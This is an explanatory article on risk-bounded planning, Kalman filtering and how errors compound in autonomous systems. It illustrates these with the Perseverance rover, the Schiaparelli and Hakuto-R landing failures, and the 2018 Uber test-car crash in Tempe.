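# Risk-bounded planning and uncertainty propagation against compounding error in autonomous systems

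## State estimates, risk bounds and the ways errors grow

Risk-bounded planning methods choose the actions of a robot, vehicle or software system so that its probability of failure stays below a limit set in advance. They come mostly from control engineering, robotics and spaceflight. An autonomous system acts on an estimate of its situation, which it computes from noisy sensors and an imperfect model. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the next action is slightly wrong too, so the system ends up somewhere other than planned and later steps build on that mistake. Engineers call this compounding error. To guard against it, risk-bounded planners compute how uncertain the estimate is and how that uncertainty changes from step to step, which is called uncertainty propagation. They then reject any plan whose probability of failure, given that uncertainty, is above the limit.

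### From sensing to acting

Most autonomous systems repeat the same cycle. An estimator uses sensor measurements to estimate the present state: where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving and what is near it. A predictor projects that state forward in time, a planner chooses actions, and motors carry out the first few before the sensors measure again. Each stage passes any error in its output to the next. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources of uncertainty: the starting state, random disturbances along the way, sensors that are noisy or measure only part of the state, wrong parameter values, and a model of the wrong form.

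NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, shows how a planner can use the uncertainty in a position estimate. The rover tracks its position by comparing camera images every few feet, and each comparison adds a small error. Mars has no satellite navigation to correct the total. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive of 655.8 m over three Martian days during which the computed uncertainty in the rover's position rose from zero to 32.92 m, about 5% of the distance. Operators on Earth mark dangerous ground on an orbital map as keep-out zones, and the onboard software enlarges these zones as the uncertainty rises, so that the rover stays clear of danger even if it is some way from its estimated position. The larger zones can also cut drives short. On the mission's 385th Martian day, according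 to *Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024), the growing uncertainty closed off a narrow corridor on the hazard map and the drive ended early.

### Belief, covariance and calibration

To calculate a probability of failure, a planner needs more than a single best guess of the state. It needs a belief, which in this field means a probability distribution over the true state of the system and its surroundings. For one quantity, such as position along a corridor, the usual belief is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The true value should lie within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time and within two about 95%.

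For several quantities at once, engineers use a covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each quantity and, for each pair, a number for how much their errors vary together. For example, if a robot is moving faster than estimated, a moment later it is also further along than estimated, so the errors in speed and position have the same sign. Because the errors are linked, a measurement of position also gives information about speed.

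The spread in a belief comes partly from randomness in the world, such as gusts or loose stones (aleatoric uncertainty), and partly from ignorance of fixed, measurable facts (epistemic uncertainty). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the diameter of a car's wheels as an example of epistemic uncertainty. The car needs the diameter to compute its speed, and the value is very uncertain just after starting, but measurements during the drive narrow it down. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. A coin toss is treated as random, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance.

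The driving framework treats the distinction as helpful but not crucial, since both kinds of uncertainty go into the same estimate of risk. That is fair as long as the calculation accounts for how the errors accumulate. The effects of gusts vary from moment to moment and partly cancel, while a wrong wheel diameter shifts the position estimate in the same direction with every turn.

Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a belief is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the software gives a 68% probability that a robot is within one metre of its estimated position, the robot should be within one metre on about 68% of many such occasions. Checking this requires an independent source of truth. For Perseverance, mapping specialists on Earth provide one by matching the rover's panoramas to orbital images by hand, which Nash and colleagues estimate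 is accurate to within about half a metre. Even a good result is an average over the occasions tested, and a robot's stated probabilities can be accurate on rock but badly wrong in sand.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The standard tool for keeping a belief up to date is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It alternates between two steps. The prediction step moves the belief forward with a model of the motion, which normally widens it, and the update step uses a measurement to narrow it. The one-dimensional version fits in a few lines, where m is the mean of the belief, v is its variance, u is the commanded movement, q is the variance of the random error in one movement, z is a measurement, and r is the variance of the measurement's error.

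Predict: m becomes m + u, and v becomes v + q.

The update step computes the gain k = v / (v + r), then replaces m with m + k(z − m) and v with (1 − k)v.

The gain lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It approaches 1 as the belief gets wider and the sensor gets more precise.

A robot starts from an exactly known position in a corridor and makes 100 moves of 1 m, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 0.1 m. Each predict step adds 0.01 to the variance, so after 100 steps the variance is 1 and the standard deviation is 1 m. A beacon on the wall then provides a position fix with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so r is 0.25 and the gain is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the estimate was 100 m and the fix reads 101 m, the new estimate is 100.8 m. The variance falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation to about 0.45 m, slightly better than with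 the beacon alone, because the estimate from the 100 moves still adds a little information.

When a filter estimates more than one quantity, the covariance lets it use a measurement of one to correct its estimate of another. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose sensor measures position every half second but never measures speed. The initial speed estimate is 4 m/s with a variance of 1. The first position reading is 0.2 m short of the prediction, and from that alone the filter lowers the speed estimate to 3.92 m/s. After the second reading, the variance of the speed estimate has fallen to 0.24. The derivation assumes that random errors average out to zero and that the model's numbers are exactly right, but not that the errors follow a bell curve. Much of the trouble in practice starts when one of those two assumptions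 fails.

The basic filter also needs linear equations, but the equations for a turning car are nonlinear. Han, Jasour and Williams (2022) mention the usual alternatives in *Non-Gaussian Risk Bounded Trajectory Optimization for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems in Uncertain Environments*. The extended Kalman filter replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations near the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen sample points through the nonlinear equations themselves. A particle filter does the same with a large number of random samples, which is more flexible but slow.

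### Four ways for errors to grow

Random errors accumulate slowly because they partly cancel, with some pushing the corridor robot forward and others pushing it back. The standard deviation of its position error rises with the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps doubles it. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, derives the same law for gyroscopes, the sensors that measure rotation. One small commercial gyroscope has a random error of 0.2° after an hour and 0.28° after two.

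A constant bias adds up with every step instead of cancelling. Suppose the wheels slip by 5%, so that each 1 m move covers only 0.95 m. After one step the shortfall is 5 cm, half the typical random error. After four steps both are 20 cm, and after a hundred the shortfall is 5 m while the typical random error is 1 m.

Errors grow faster still when a system adds them up twice, as it does when it computes position from measured acceleration. USAFA ECE's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course text, sets an exercise in which an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.02 m/s². The velocity error grows in proportion to time and the position error with the square of time, reaching 36 m after one minute. Woodman found an average position error of more than 150 m after a minute with a small low-cost unit, mainly because of noise in the gyroscopes. This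 noise tilts the estimate of which way is down, so the system mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration, and adding that up twice can turn mild noise into a large position error.

Unstable dynamics multiply existing errors. For example, a pole standing on its end falls faster the further it leans. If each step makes the error 1.1 times as large, 50 steps make it about 117 times as large. At that rate, an initial error ten times smaller takes only about 24 more steps to reach the same size.

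The risk of failure grows with the number of steps even when no error accumulates between them. A robot that gets through each step with probability 0.99 gets through 100 steps with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), a study of route choice for damaged robots, multiplies the success rates of a route's stretches and counts the route as feasible if the product is at least 0.7. A route with ten equally hard stretches therefore needs a success rate of about 96.5% on each. Multiplying the rates assumes that the outcomes of the stretches are independent, which is often untrue.

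| What goes wrong | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error of 0.1 m per step (standard deviation of the total) | 0.32 m | 0.71 m | 1 m |
| Slip of 5% on every 1 m step | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| Starting error of 1 cm, growing 1.1-fold per step | 2.6 cm | 1.2 m | 138 m |
| 1% chance of failure per step (probability of no failure so far) | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

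The ranking of error sources changes with the length of the task, so a short test can misidentify the largest one. Sale and colleagues describe a similar pattern in general terms. Over short horizons, uncertainty in the starting state often dominates. Accumulated noise then matters more, and over long horizons wrong parameters and models tend to dominate.

### What feedback can and cannot stop

Feedback limits error growth by measuring again and correcting. If the corridor robot gets a beacon fix after every step, the standard deviation of its position settles at about 0.21 m however far it drives. The textbook *Data Assimilation* (2015) derives the rule that the inverse of the new variance is the sum of the inverses of the predicted variance and the sensor's variance. The new variance therefore cannot exceed the sensor's, however uncertain the prediction was. This is also true of an unstable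 system. If the error grows 1.1-fold per step, with no other noise, and each fix has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the standard deviation of the estimate also settles at about 0.21 m. These results assume that the sensor measures the quantity whose error is growing. Sale and colleagues note that if no observation can distinguish two states, the uncertainty between them is permanent.

Even with a good state estimate, the controller has to correct the robot's course often enough to keep the error from growing. If the error grows 1.1-fold per step and each correction halves it, correcting every 5 steps multiplies the error by about 0.81 per round, while correcting every 10 steps multiplies it by about 1.3.

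Position fixes reduce the error caused by a bias but don't remove it. With 5% slip and a fix after every step, the estimate settles about 0.23 m ahead of the true position, whereas without fixes the error would grow by 5 m every hundred steps. Feedback can't limit the accumulated risk of failure in the same way, because a crash can't be corrected afterwards. It can lower the chance of failure at each step, but the probability of completing every step still falls as the number of steps grows. For a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, the robot needs a failure rate of at most about one in 10,000 per step.

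NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the Perseverance rover, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) that onboard software can now match a panorama from the rover's cameras to orbital maps and find the rover's position to within about 25 cm. The rover first used the software in regular operations on 2 February 2026. On 264 panoramas from earlier in the mission, the method's average error was 0.36 m, according to *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

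An accepted fix resets the computed uncertainty to nearly zero. A wrong fix is therefore worse than none, because the keep-out zones would shrink around an incorrect position estimate. To guard against this, the software runs the calculation at least twice and compares the results, caps the size of the correction, and sets confidence thresholds. In a test in January 2025, two runs differed by 1 mm, probably because of corrupted memory, so the check rejected the result.

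### What a covariance leaves out

If the wheels of the robot that gets a single fix after 100 steps slip by 5%, but the model assumes no slip, the robot is at 95 m while the estimate is 100 m. The standard deviation is still 1 m, the same as without slip, because the variance formula includes the assumed noise levels q and r but not the robot's actual path. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states the general result that the Kalman filter's covariance update "is independent of the data". A small covariance means that the model predicts small errors, but it isn't evidence that the actual errors are small.

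When the beacon reads 95 m, the estimate moves to 96 m. The remaining error of 1 m is more than twice the new standard deviation of 0.45 m. The innovation, which is the gap between measurement and prediction, is a sign of trouble here because it is 5 m, while the model implies a typical gap of about 1.1 m. Chiani and colleagues note that engineers often use past innovations to adjust q and r, and warn that setting q too low can make the filter diverge.

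In an extreme case, q is zero, the slipping robot starts with no information about its position, and it receives a fix after every step. The gain falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, so each new fix gets less weight than the one before. After 100 fixes, the stated standard deviation is 5 cm but the estimate is almost 2.5 m out, even though the beacon has worked throughout.

Innovations can also fail to reveal an error. If someone mounted the beacon 2 m from its marked position on the map, its readings would still agree with one another, and the estimate would settle 2 m from the truth without any unusual innovations. Sale and colleagues argue that no single model can be used on its own to determine whether it is the right model. This seems slightly too strong, since a 5 m innovation is a clear sign that something is wrong, although it doesn't show whether the wheels slipped, the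 beacon moved or the map is wrong.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A risk bound is a stated upper limit on the probability, or sometimes the expected amount, of failure over a whole task. With Δ for the limit, it reads:

P(failure at any point during the task) ≤ Δ

A chance constraint is a requirement in a planning problem that something hold with at least a given probability. The planner looks for the optimal plan that satisfies it. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) summarizes the usual method as dividing Δ among the constraints and solving an ordinary planning problem with tighter margins.

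A plan can meet a risk limit at every time step and still be likely to collide at some point. Han and colleagues minimise expected cost while limiting the probability of hitting each obstacle at each time step to Δ. A plan of 100 steps that used up a 1% allowance at every step would have a 63% chance of collision if the steps were independent. *Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2025) instead finds the worst moment on each possible path and limits the probability that the safety condition is broken at that moment, so the limit covers the whole path.

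*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives two alternatives to a risk bound, the highest cost over a given set of disturbances and the mean cost. A worst-case guarantee is stronger than a risk bound when one is available. But if disturbances are modeled with a normal distribution, they have no maximum size, so every movement has some chance of failure, and a rule that allows none would keep the robot from moving. Engineers therefore assume a limit on the disturbances, and the guarantee holds only while the disturbances stay within that limit.

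Minimising average cost has the opposite weakness. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes with a 2% chance of a crash and another takes 14 minutes with a 0.1% chance. If a crash counts as 100 minutes, the averages are 11.8 and 14.1 minutes, so the planner chooses the riskier route. It will keep choosing that route unless a crash counts as more than about 220 minutes. A 1% risk bound rules the route out however heavily a crash is weighted. But the bound doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so some planners use measures such as the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, which *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends for distributions with long tails.

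A risk percentage also means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* sets a risk target of 5%, which is the maximum expected share of missions in which the planner picks an infeasible route. The total includes missions the planner declines. The target does not limit falls or failed missions. If the planner declined 900 of 1,000 missions, it could pick an infeasible route in 50 of the remaining 100 and still meet the target.

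The planner computes the probability from the belief, so any error in the belief carries over to the bound. Suppose the slipping robot has to turn left once it has passed a ledge that ends at the 97 m mark. Before any fix, its position estimate is 100 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The computed chance that it is still alongside the ledge is about 0.13%, well inside a 1% bound, so it turns. It is actually at 95 m and hits the ledge. A stricter bound would hardly have helped. A 1% bound requires a margin of 2.3 m past the ledge, and a one-in-a-million bound requires 4.8 m, which is still less than the 5 m the robot had lost to slip.

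## The Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R landers misjudge their altitude

The slipping robot hit the ledge because its position estimate was wrong by far more than its stated uncertainty. Two spacecraft crashed for much the same reason. Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars in October 2016, and Hakuto-R Mission 1, from the Japanese company ispace, attempted a Moon landing in April 2023. In both cases the altitude sensor worked correctly, but the onboard software computed that the lander was at or below ground level while it was still kilometres above the surface.

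### One second of saturation

Schiaparelli carried a single inertial measurement unit, which contained gyroscopes and accelerometers. The software calculated the capsule's attitude (the direction it was pointing) by adding up the gyroscopes' rotation rates over time, so an error in one rate stayed in all later estimates. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) describes what happened next, based on the European Space Agency (ESA) inquiry into the crash.

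The parachute opened at 14:45:23 UTC, at about twice the speed of sound, and the capsule began to swing about 2.5 times a second. One gyroscope saturated, meaning that the capsule was turning faster than the gyroscope could measure. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) puts the limit at about 187.5° per second. The unit set a flag, and while the flag was set, the software assumed that the capsule was turning at exactly the limit.

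The saturation lasted about one second, which at 187.5° per second adds up to 187.5° of rotation. The capsule was actually swinging back and forth, so much of its movement cancelled out. The attitude estimate ended up about 165° wrong, as if the capsule were hanging almost upside down.

The swinging soon died away and the descent continued normally. At 14:46:19 the radar altimeter came on and began to give correct distances to the ground. It measured along the capsule's own axis, so the software had to convert each distance d into an altitude h using the angle θ between that axis and the vertical:

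h = d × cos θ

Aboudan and colleagues report a reading of 4,764 m along the central beam at 14:46:38, when the capsule's actual tilt was about 5°. The cosine of 5° is 0.996, so the altitude was about 4,750 m. The cosine of 165° is −0.966, so the same reading at that angle gives −4,602 m. The software's computed altitude would have differed slightly, because the actual tilt also affected the calculation, but it would still have been negative.

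The software compared the changes in altitude and velocity from the radar with those from the inertial unit, and detected a conflict that lasted more than five seconds. The designers had expected any such conflict to come from a radar fault. They also knew that the capsule couldn't land without the radar, so they had programmed the software to start using its data after the time limit even if the conflict remained. Tolker-Nielsen said the software "was instructed to mix inconsistent information".

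The lander's true altitude was about 3.7 km, but the wrong angle turned this into roughly −3.6 km. That was below any threshold for releasing the parachute, so the capsule dropped it at 14:46:49 and started its engines two seconds later. The software was to shut the engines down once the lander's combined energy of height and speed fell below a set value. In Mars's gravity, the negative altitude contributed about −13,000 joules per kilogram, while a speed of 80 m/s contributed only about +3,200. The condition was met at once, and the engines stopped after three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

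### The simulations behind the margin

The project team believed the flag's persistence, the length of time it stays set, was 15 milliseconds. But nobody recorded the value when accepting the unit from its supplier or tested how the unit behaved in saturation after delivery. A rate of 187.5° per second over 15 milliseconds gives a rotation of less than 3°, and the inquiry board thought the landing would probably have succeeded with this setting. The software also had the sign of the saturated rate wrong, but this made no difference because the actual attitude error was large enough to be just as bad in either direction.

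Nobody had planned for saturation because the engineers saw no need to in their simulation results. They set their margins with Monte Carlo analysis, simulating the descent many times with randomly varied inputs and examining the spread of results. Some simulated rotation rates exceeded 150° per second, 80% of the gyroscope's range, but the team did not test the worst combinations of inputs around that case.

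The simulated parachute was also too gentle. The model left out the pulsing of a parachute's open area at supersonic speed, and the board concluded that this effect alone could explain the high rates. The model also assumed that the parachute would start to inflate in line with the capsule's attitude, contrary to NASA's experience. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own more detailed model after the crash, a significant number of the simulated descents exceeded the limit. The board judged that rates high enough to saturate the gyroscope "were to be expected".

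More simulations with the original model would not have helped. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how often something happens in the model, but the modeled parachute behaved better than the real one. Tolker-Nielsen calls Monte Carlo results meaningless if one submodel isn't representative enough. The board also wanted worst-case analysis, in which engineers start from the harshest conditions they can expect and push the most influential quantities further.

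### A 3 km step at a crater rim

The software on Hakuto-R Mission 1 rejected correct altitude readings. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 km and kept to the plan for about an hour. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the altitude from the lander's inertial unit had come to agree with its laser range finder. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km and the laser reading jumped by the same amount. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the range finder from then on.

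The lander finished braking about 5 km above the surface, though its estimated altitude was zero. It kept descending at about 1 m/s. At that speed the remaining 5 km would have taken 83 minutes, and the lander ran out of fuel first. It then fell and hit the Moon at more than 100 m/s. The rim explains about 3 km of the error. ispace's announcement doesn't explain the other 2 km, but one possible source is drift in the inertial estimate after the software rejected the laser's readings.

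Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the rule that rejected the readings was meant "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The aim was reasonable, and the rule might have caused no trouble at the original landing site, a plain called Lacus Somniorum. ispace changed the site after the mission's main design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace picked the crater only a month before the December 2022 launch and had done its extensive testing for the plain.

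### How a correct reading fails the test

ispace describes its rule only as rejecting readings with a large gap from the estimate. The usual version, which Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out, compares the gap with the size of gap that the filter predicts. In one dimension, with the symbols used earlier for the Kalman filter, the gap or innovation is z − m and its predicted variance is S = v + r. The filter accepts the reading if

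(z − m)² / S ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold. Engineers take τ from the chi-square distribution, which describes how this ratio varies when the model is right. With τ = 9, the filter accepts readings within three standard deviations of the prediction, and it should wrongly reject only about 0.3% of valid ones.

A hypothetical lander has an altitude estimate with a standard deviation of 80 m and a laser altimeter with a standard deviation of 60 m. The variances are 6,400 and 3,600 m², so S is 10,000 m² and the predicted spread is 100 m. When the lander crosses a rim, the ground drops by 3,000 m and the laser measures the new altitude exactly. The gap between the measured and predicted altitudes is now 30 standard deviations. The squared gap divided by S is 900, far above the limit of 9, so the filter rejects the correct reading.

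Under a normal distribution, a gap that size has a probability of about one in 10^197, so something in the model must be wrong. As with the slipping robot, the gap alone does not show which part is wrong. In this example, v covers errors in the lander's own motion but not steps in the ground, and a filter that treats every failed test as a sensor fault will attribute the gap to a laser fault.

The filter rejects the next reading too, because a rejection leaves the estimate unchanged and its variance grows only by the filter's allowance for random motion. If that allowance is 100 m² per reading, the filter rejects 9,900 readings before its predicted spread reaches 1,000 m and a reading passes the test. At one reading per second, that takes two and three-quarter hours.

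A filter gets into this situation more easily when it is overconfident, meaning that its covariance is smaller than its real errors justify. One cause is a very precise measurement that depends nonlinearly on the state. The filter's linear approximation makes the covariance shrink faster than the errors, and the filter then gives little weight to later readings even when they differ greatly from its predictions. *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), recommends underweighting, which means deliberately letting such a measurement reduce the covariance by less than the standard formula would.

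Rejecting readings also biases the data that engineers use to check a filter. Or proves that readings which pass the test have a smaller spread than all valid readings, even when all the filter's assumptions hold. With a cutoff at two standard deviations, the variance of the accepted gaps is only about 77% of the true variance. An engineer looking at those gaps will think the filter is too cautious. Shrinking the predicted spread to match them raises the share of valid readings that the filter rejects from about 4.6% to about 8%. The correction is simple because the shrinkage factor depends only on the cutoff and the number of measured quantities.

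### Inflating the covariance instead

A filter can also keep a surprising reading but give it less weight. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for estimates of another craft's rotation and direction. If the ratio in the test is above the threshold, the filter multiplies the measurement's variance by the ratio divided by the threshold. For the invented lander, the ratio is 900 and the threshold is 9, so the laser's variance increases a hundredfold. The reading then moves the estimate by 52 m, and each later reading moves it further.

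The table compares this with the alternatives for the same lander, assuming that the ground is flat beyond the rim.

| How the filter handles the 3,000 m jump | Correction from the first reading | Readings needed to get within 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects gaps above three standard deviations | 0 m | 9,901 |
| Adds 1,000 m of terrain uncertainty to the laser's error | 19 m | about 360 |
| Inflates the laser's variance according to the surprise | 52 m | 47 |
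| Adds 1,000 m of terrain uncertainty to the altitude estimate | 2,989 m | 1 |

Adding 1,000 m of extra uncertainty to the sensor's error makes the filter give the laser less weight, whereas adding it to the altitude estimate makes the filter give the laser more weight. The latter is appropriate at a crater rim, where the previous estimate of height above ground is out of date. But a broken laser stuck 3,000 m too high would then pull the estimate away just as quickly. It would be sensible to add the uncertainty to the estimate only where a map shows steep ground.

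After the crash, Aboudan and colleagues treated Schiaparelli's inertial data similarly, reconstructing the descent with an extended Kalman filter followed by a backward pass through the data. For the moments around the parachute opening, they raised the standard deviation of the affected rotation rate a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10° per second. Their stated uncertainty in altitude was 7.8 km when the heat shield came off, but radar measurements had reduced it to 39 m by the end of the data. An allowance of 10° per second for one second is far too small to cover a 165° error, and the team also had to replace the saturated rates with a reconstruction of the real ones. That reconstruction isn't available to software running during the descent, which would need to treat the attitude as almost unknown after a second of saturation.

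### Which checks would have caught the errors

Almost any plausibility check, which compares a computed value with what is physically possible, would have caught Schiaparelli's altitude error. The inquiry board's list of checks includes the rules that altitude can't be negative and that it can't go from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The attitude error could have been caught earlier, when the radar came on. The capsule's estimate had it nearly upside down, which would have pointed the radar at the sky, but the radar was getting echoes from the ground.

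The radar could even have replaced the bad estimate. It had four beams at different angles, and over flat ground four distances are enough to calculate altitude and tilt without a gyroscope. Aboudan and colleagues applied this method to two sets of readings and got 5,544 m with a tilt of 20.5°, then 4,756 m with a tilt of 4.9°. Both sets date from before the software overrode its own failed check. The board believed a landing was still possible at that stage if the software had used the radar this way.

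The onboard comparison had already failed for five seconds, though, so detection alone wasn't the problem. The software had nothing else to switch to. Tolker-Nielsen connects this with money, saying that the project gave up its backup electronics partway through to save costs, then took shortcuts in fault handling under pressure to make the launch date.

A ban on negative altitudes would not have helped Hakuto-R at the crater rim, because its altitude estimate was still plausible there. The useful evidence was in the rejected readings. If a filter should reject 0.3% of valid readings, ten rejections in a row will almost never happen by chance, so either the sensor or the model has failed. The software could then have compared the rejected readings with each other. If the changes between them matched the lander's measured motion, the laser was probably working. A terrain map would have been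 better still, because the software could have used it to predict the jump in measured altitude at the rim.

Near the end, Hakuto-R's motion also contradicted its altitude estimate, because the estimate had reached zero but the lander was still descending at 1 m/s without touching the ground. A check for this contradiction would have come very late, and it's not clear that the lander still had enough fuel to descend another 5 km.

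Schiaparelli's software was set to use the altitude sensor after five seconds of conflict, whatever the comparison showed. That rule might well have saved Hakuto-R, whose software ignored the sensor. Ignoring it would not have saved Schiaparelli, which had no other way to find its height. Since neither rule is right in general, the software needs a third piece of evidence when two sources disagree, such as a map, an echo or the lack of a touchdown by the expected time.

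Carpenter and D'Souza also want human operators to be able to overrule the rejection test and to reset the covariance without changing the estimate. Either intervention might have worked at the Moon, where a signal from Earth arrives in just over a second. Operators probably could not have intervened in time at Mars, because signals take minutes each way and Schiaparelli's whole descent lasted about six minutes.

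### The risk each lander would have computed

A risk bound based on either lander's own estimate would not have prevented the crash. Suppose Hakuto-R's software had refused any plan with more than a 1% chance of running out of fuel above the ground. With an estimated altitude of zero and a standard deviation of, say, 100 m, the true altitude of 5 km was 50 standard deviations away. The computed risk would have been almost zero, so the plan would have passed even a limit of one in a billion. Schiaparelli's checks treated the attitude estimate as perfect, in effect giving it zero variance. Because the lander's estimated altitude was below the surface, the computed risk of a fall after engine shutdown would have been zero.

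A risk bound could have helped if the belief had included the possibility that the altitude estimate was wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Hakuto-R's designers had assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a laser fault that makes the reading jump by 3 km, and the same probability to terrain that causes such a jump. Once the jump occurs, the two explanations are equally likely, so the lander has a 50% chance of being 3 km higher than its estimate. A plan to use up the fuel on a slow final descent would then exceed any reasonable risk limit. The planner would have to look for a safer plan, such as checking the laser against the lander's motion before slowing down.

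A risk limit would have been most useful for Schiaparelli during the design work. The design would have met a cap on the probability of saturation under the project's parachute model, but quite possibly not under the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's, which produced saturation in many runs.

### Hakuto-R Mission 2

ispace lost a second lander, Resilience, on 6 June 2025, and altitude was again the problem. This time the sensor really did fail. ispace (2025) traced the crash to the hardware of the laser range finder, which probably either deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start, and ruled out the guidance software. The software changes made after Mission 1 had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025).

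Sookdeo (2025) reported in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* that the range finder gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, the lander was 193 m above the surface and moving at 42 m/s at last contact. Stopping in that distance would have required decelerating at about 4.6 m/s², nearly three times lunar gravity, on top of the thrust needed to support the lander's weight.

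Without altitude readings, a well-built filter would have shown a wide and growing uncertainty and correctly computed a high risk of a crash. That only helps a lander that has another way to find its height or time to try again. An outside review panel, whose members included Christopher D'Souza of the NASA handbook, reported in March 2026. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists the panel's seven recommendations, including better fault detection and recovery, using leftover fuel to reduce the landing risk, and terrain-relative navigation, which finds a lander's position by matching the ground below to a map. ispace says it will install such a navigation system on future landers.

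## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

Schiaparelli's software treated a badly wrong attitude estimate as exact, and the software in an Uber test car did much the same with its label for an object on the road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car approached at about 45 mph. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 m away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

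Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had developed the driving system and was testing it with an employee, the operator, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline taken from the car's data.

### From first detection to impact

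The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were.

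Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It then had only a single position, which wasn't enough to tell which way the object was moving.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None, new class | Standing still |
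| 3.9 | Vehicle | In use | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Lost at each switch | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None, new class | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | In use | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None, new class | Along the car's lane, directly in its way |

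The woman was walking towards the car's lane the whole time. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would either stay still outside that lane or travel along the one beside it, so it did not brake for her. It then planned to steer around her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later she was blocking that path too.

Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In effect, the software gave crossings away from crosswalks a probability close to zero, although ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing that way.

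### The one-second delay

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard again and looked for another path. ATG called this delay action suppression. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her that it had started. ATG said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

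If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Removing only the delay would have changed little. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 m away when the delay began. The jerk limit made the braking force build up slowly, so immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The car needed about 42 m to stop within the original limits, so it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point the software was still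 predicting a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

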